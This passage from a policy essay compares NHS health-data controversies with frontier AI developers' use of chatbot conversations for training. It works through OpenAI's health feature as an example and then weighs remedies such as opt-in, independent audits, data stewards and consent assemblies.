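Some of the people Ajmani and colleagues interviewed were reluctant, but Falen, a mental health clinician, was glad to label data for a company that builds AI for therapists. She knew what the model was for and could turn down sessions she found too distressing. Fiona moderated content for another company without realising that her work was training AI. The company had told her the job might be "slightly challenging", then gave her gruesome videos of the war in her home country and no way to refuse them. Both women worked for companies, but only Falen, who knew the purpose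 of her work and could refuse parts of it, was content. Two people are too few to show that choice matters more than who holds the data.

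## What do the NHS cases imply for frontier AI developers?

People in the NHS disputes asked whether anybody had expected the data to be used that way, where it might go next, whether promises would still hold if plans changed, who would be responsible for a breach, and who stood to gain. They rarely argued about whether they trusted an organisation in general. A frontier developer can ask the same five questions about its training data. Good answers would not satisfy everyone. Some of Palantir's opponents, for example, object to the company whatever it does with data. But outsiders can check the answers more easily than they can check a company's claim to be trustworthy.

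| Test | NHS experience behind it |
|---|---|
| Would the use surprise people? | Royal Free patients did not know that DeepMind had their records |
| Who may receive the data next? | Hospital records reached actuaries who advised insurers |
| What happens if ownership or strategy changes? | DeepMind's health team moved into Google |
| Who answers for a breach? | The hospital answered to the regulator, and the patients' group claim against the companies failed |
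| Who gains? | Care.data's aims included economic growth, and critics feared that companies would benefit at patients' expense |

### A health conversation under a default setting

Suppose an American pastes a cholesterol result into her personal ChatGPT account. She adds that her father had a heart attack at 50 and that she has stopped taking her tablets. She has never opened her settings, so OpenAI may keep the conversation and train on it.

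*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. More than 80% were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Older users were as concerned as younger ones but only about half as likely to know. Those who knew used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and the difference was about twice that associated with an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that many people leave the default training setting on because they don't know about it.

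Even a careful user could be wrong about the rules. When OpenAI launched its health feature in July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using connected medical records. For new connections since September, the default has been to "allow low-risk actions", which permits more than reading. An autumn copy of the feature's help page still included OpenAI's July promise about training, but the company has since narrowed that promise, so someone who correctly remembers that copy would now be mistaken about it.

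Memory can also surprise users. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), users treat health questions as temporary consultations, while ChatGPT's memory turns what they disclose into lasting profile entries. Under OpenAI's health notice, users can choose whether their conversations and memories help train its models, so a saved detail may also become training data.

OpenAI's health notice allows disclosure to a fairly short list of recipients: its contractors, parties in a business transaction, and anyone to whom the law requires disclosure. The company says it does not sell personal data. But *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, points out that lawyers can subpoena these conversations, which lack the legal protection of clinical ones.

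Users may care more about OpenAI's own reviewers seeing their conversations than about any outside recipient. In an experiment within Zou's survey, each person saw six pairs of hypothetical plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied in price and in whether they allowed human review of conversations, training on conversations, and sponsored content in answers. A feature's dollar value is its effect on choices divided by the effect of a $1 price rise. On average, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out and $2.97 to avoid training. For highly sensitive tasks, the figures rose to $15.24 and $4.35.

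OpenAI's default permits both training and some human review, so by this model a user with a sensitive question would pay nearly $20 a month to avoid both. The amounts are rough because nobody spent real money, and the analysis dropped the choices in which people rejected both plans, which may have removed the most worried users. Still, the recipient clearly matters, since people seem to mind a stranger reading their words more than a company training a model on them.

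Someone who discusses their health with ChatGPT has little protection if OpenAI's ownership or strategy changes. The Royal Free could have refused to let Google Health take over from DeepMind, but no hospital can refuse a change at OpenAI on a user's behalf, and OpenAI changed its promise about health chats within four months. Choosing a company for its privacy terms helps only until those terms change. *Engagement-Optimized Care* describes several people who had preferred Claude to ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy protections at the time, and Anthropic has also changed its terms.

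If something went wrong, OpenAI alone would be accountable. HIPAA, the American health privacy law, does not cover consumer health apps (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*). For its consumer health feature, OpenAI does not offer the contract that HIPAA requires between a healthcare provider and its contractors. An American user would have to rely on state laws, federal action against deceptive practices, and the company's own terms. A British user could complain to the ICO, which could investigate the company directly.

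OpenAI has a better answer than care.data had to the question of who gains. It says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, and better answers would help many of them, including people who pay nothing. But a user would get the same assistant if she refused to let OpenAI train on her data, so the benefit is not a return for sharing it. OpenAI also doesn't offer contributors the kinds of terms that Londoners wanted for NHS data, such as a share of the benefits and a yearly public report on who had used the data.

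Surprise is the most serious failure in this example, and also the cheapest to fix, because OpenAI could simply ask her.

### Where the comparison fails

Patients who dislike what the NHS does with their records can't easily get their care elsewhere, but chatbot users can switch. Four in five of Zou's respondents had tried a second assistant. Staying with a chatbot is therefore slightly better evidence that someone accepts how their data is used than staying with the NHS, at least among users who know their data is used for training.

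Users who switch to another chatbot may still have their conversations used for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 documents from six chatbot developers and found that all six trained on users' conversations. Google and Meta did not give a clear way to opt out. Users who switch also lose the saved history that makes an assistant useful. Switching doesn't help people whose posts a crawler copied, because they have no account to close.

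Developers can also object that medical confidentiality is a special duty that doctors owe to patients but software companies generally do not owe to users. On this view, training on a cholesterol result that a user typed in is not the same wrong as passing on a hospital record. This is a fair legal point, but *Engagement-Optimized Care* finds that a sense of privacy draws many people to chatbots for emotional disclosures, and calls that sense illusory. If the test is what people expect, a company without this duty should warn users clearly and should not be held to a lower standard.

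The comparison is weakest for text from the web, because the data has no single giver. A hospital knows whose blood it tested, but a forum's owner did not write the members' posts, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that site owners only stand in for the rights holders. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, describe how writers' work reaches developers through publishers and platforms, sometimes under licences the writers never agreed to. They want writers, readers and companies to negotiate when a model must credit its sources for each use. Crediting sources reliably is still largely an unsolved technical problem, and it would also require developers to disclose their training data.

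### The developers' case

Developers can reply that people have already shown what they think by using the products in enormous numbers. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, estimates that 115 million American adults used AI chatbots in 2026. On average, people said they would want $124.50 to give up these tools for a month, which comes to about $172 billion a year across all users. If everyone valued the tools at the median of $11.40, the total would be only about $16 billion, so most of the benefit goes to a minority who depend on them heavily.

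Even the lower figure is a large benefit, and it is separate from what the companies earn. It still doesn't show that users agree to training, because people can value a service and object to one of its terms. Users' trust doesn't show agreement either. Zou found that users of an assistant were more likely than non-users to rate it as trustworthy, by 24 percentage points for ChatGPT and 35 for Claude. Zou concludes that use builds trust in the newer platforms, but people who already trust a company are also more likely to try its product.

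Developers also argue that one person's data hardly affects a model. Foresight trained on far less data than frontier models do, but its training data still held more than 10 billion events from 57 million people. That is about 175 events per person, so removing one patient would have made no noticeable difference to its forecasts.

One person's data hardly affects a model's average behaviour, but a model can also memorise a rare passage, and researchers have extracted training text from finished models. The small average effect is also a reason to honour objections, because a developer loses almost nothing by leaving out one person's data. Losses grow when many people refuse. Kyi and colleagues cite work showing that people who withhold data together can damage the systems that rely on it, which gives a group influence that its members lack individually.

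Loakman and Lin report the argument that a country requiring permission for all training data would put its companies behind rivals in countries with looser copyright laws. That may be a good reason for a government to override some objections, much as doctors must report certain infections even without the patient's consent. But the argument does not show that people consented, so a government that did this should say openly that it was overriding them.

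### Ways to earn consent, or to need less trust

People distrust data holders for different reasons, and each remedy answers only some of them.

| Remedy | Reason for distrust that it answers | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | The company uses data outside the setting in which people gave it | Later changes of plan, and people without accounts |
| Independent audit | Nobody can check future uses or hold the company to account | Objections to profit |
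| Secure environment | The data may spread to other organisations | Objections to the purpose |
| Separate steward | The company may change its owner or its mind | Whether people trust the steward |
| Consent assembly | The company sets the terms alone | People who would still refuse |
| Publicly run model | Companies profit from data that people gave freely | Distrust of the state |

The best behavioural evidence on opt-in comes from Wildemann and Ambach's Swiss experiment, in which 91.7% of participants agreed to donate their conversations. In 120 written comments, people described donating as a way to improve AI tools, support democracy or help research. Few of these motives would apply to a commercial chatbot, and most people who could restrict how their conversations were used allowed only academic research.

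Opt-in may also make the data less representative. Older participants were less likely to donate, and each higher level of education raised the odds of donating by about half. Only 17 people refused, so these estimates are rough. A well-publicised opt-out might work nearly as well as opt-in, since Viberg Johansson and colleagues found that telling people and letting them refuse was as acceptable as asking for consent. Zou's prices suggest that developers should at least ask about training and human review separately, since many people who would refuse human review might accept training.

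**Independent audit.** Committee review had the second-largest effect on acceptance in the experiment by Viberg Johansson and colleagues. But the audits in the NHS cases had weaknesses. The Royal Free commissioned its own auditors, whose legal reasoning the National Data Guardian rejected, and PwC did not check what recipients had done with hospital records. An AI developer's auditor would need access to the training data itself, and the developer should not control the auditor's appointment.

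The public seems to want outside oversight. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults which of six arrangements they would trust to manage powerful AI systems. Respondents preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the US government, a foreign government, a private company or no oversight. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in seven countries, people also tended to prefer public governance to self-regulation by companies. Both studies were about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence about training data.

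A hospital could keep its records in a secure environment on its own system and let a developer train there, as university researchers did with Foresight. The deliberations suggest that people become more comfortable with companies once they understand such controls. Training this way would suit a specialised medical model better than a frontier one, which needs far more computing power than Foresight's eight processors. The developer would also want to take away the finished model, including anything it had memorised. The arrangement would help little with chatbot conversations, because the developer already holds them. Better security would not have solved Foresight's problem, which was its purpose.

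Users' conversations could instead go to a separate steward, a body legally required to act for the users, and developers would apply to it for access. Lawyers have discussed such "data trusts" for years, and *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) cites a 2019 paper on them. The steward could refuse a new use even if the developer's plans had changed, a protection that ChatGPT's health users lacked.

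The evidence on whether people would trust a data steward is mixed. Job seekers in the fairness experiment rated storage at research centres 20 points more acceptable than storage at companies. Chinese respondents preferred a neutral third party for general health information but a hospital for sensitive information. Care.data is a warning, because HSCIC was a kind of steward and few patients had heard of it. A steward might also come to depend on developers' fees, so its funding would matter as much as its legal duties.

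*AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, a 2026 paper on collective control of AI, argues that small groups of decision-makers usually choose the training data alone, and that the public should help decide. Kyi and colleagues describe in detail how consent assemblies might make this work. A company or regulator would submit a written request, and a body such as the data protection authority would randomly select a varied group, including people with different attitudes to privacy. The members would question the company and independent experts, then accept the request, accept it with conditions or reject it. A new assembly would meet if the technology or the law changed.

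The assembly would first consider the purpose, then set different rules for different kinds of organisation if necessary, partly because a separate assembly for every company would be impractical. Kyi and colleagues propose recording the decisions in codes of conduct under European data protection law. These codes need a body to enforce them.

Assemblies are the only one of these remedies that gives a voice to people who can't be asked individually, such as someone who appears in a friend's photograph. No assembly of this kind has yet decided on AI training. Kyi and colleagues imagine one that refuses a start-up's request to buy users' old photographs from several platforms. The closest real evidence comes from NHS England's deliberations, where most participants accepted companies' involvement on conditions. But they were considering medical research with data that the NHS would keep, so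 the imagined refusal could still be realistic.

An assembly also can't consent for a person in the sense that UK law requires. NHS England's participants kept the individual opt-out for research even though they supported it, and an assembly on AI training might well want an opt-out too.

Swiss public universities built Apertus, a large open model, and people were willing to give it their conversations. But removing the profit motive may not be enough to win support elsewhere. In a Clemson study, Americans were as willing to talk to a chatbot from OpenAI as to one from a government agency. In the UK, only 38% of people trusted the government to act in their best interest, so a model run by the NHS or a university might win more support than one run by ministers. People whom public institutions have treated badly could also trust a public model less than a private one.

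### Is "social licence" too vague to be useful?

Wildemann and Ambach describe a social licence for AI as residents' collective willingness to contribute data because they find the project legitimate and trustworthy. Their donation rate doesn't establish that the project had such a licence, because it came from 205 people who had agreed to take part in a study. It also doesn't show what proportion of the Swiss public would need to agree, for how long, or for which uses. Without a way to tell when a licence exists, it is hard to see how anyone could grant or withdraw one.

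The vagueness also makes the term useful for public relations. A developer could commission a poll with a favourably worded question, hold a few workshops and announce that it had earned a social licence, without changing its defaults. Someone could use the Swiss study in the same way by quoting the 91.7% and leaving out the restrictions that people chose. The word "licence" makes this worse because it suggests a formal permission that some authority could have refused.

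The term "social licence" is still useful for explaining why a lawful scheme failed, which is how Carter and colleagues used it for care.data. It is much less useful to an organisation that wants to show it has permission, and a developer would do better to publish its answers to the five tests. Those answers, such as a list of everyone who may read a conversation, would be specific enough for critics to disprove if they were false.

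Consent is harder to withdraw from frontier developers than it was from the NHS. GPs could block care.data because the scheme needed their records, and an email from two doctors' bodies got Foresight paused within a week. No comparable group can stop a frontier developer. Website owners can block its crawlers and users can opt out of training, but neither step affects models already trained on their data. A developer that wants to claim a social licence should say in advance who could withdraw it and what the developer would then stop doing.
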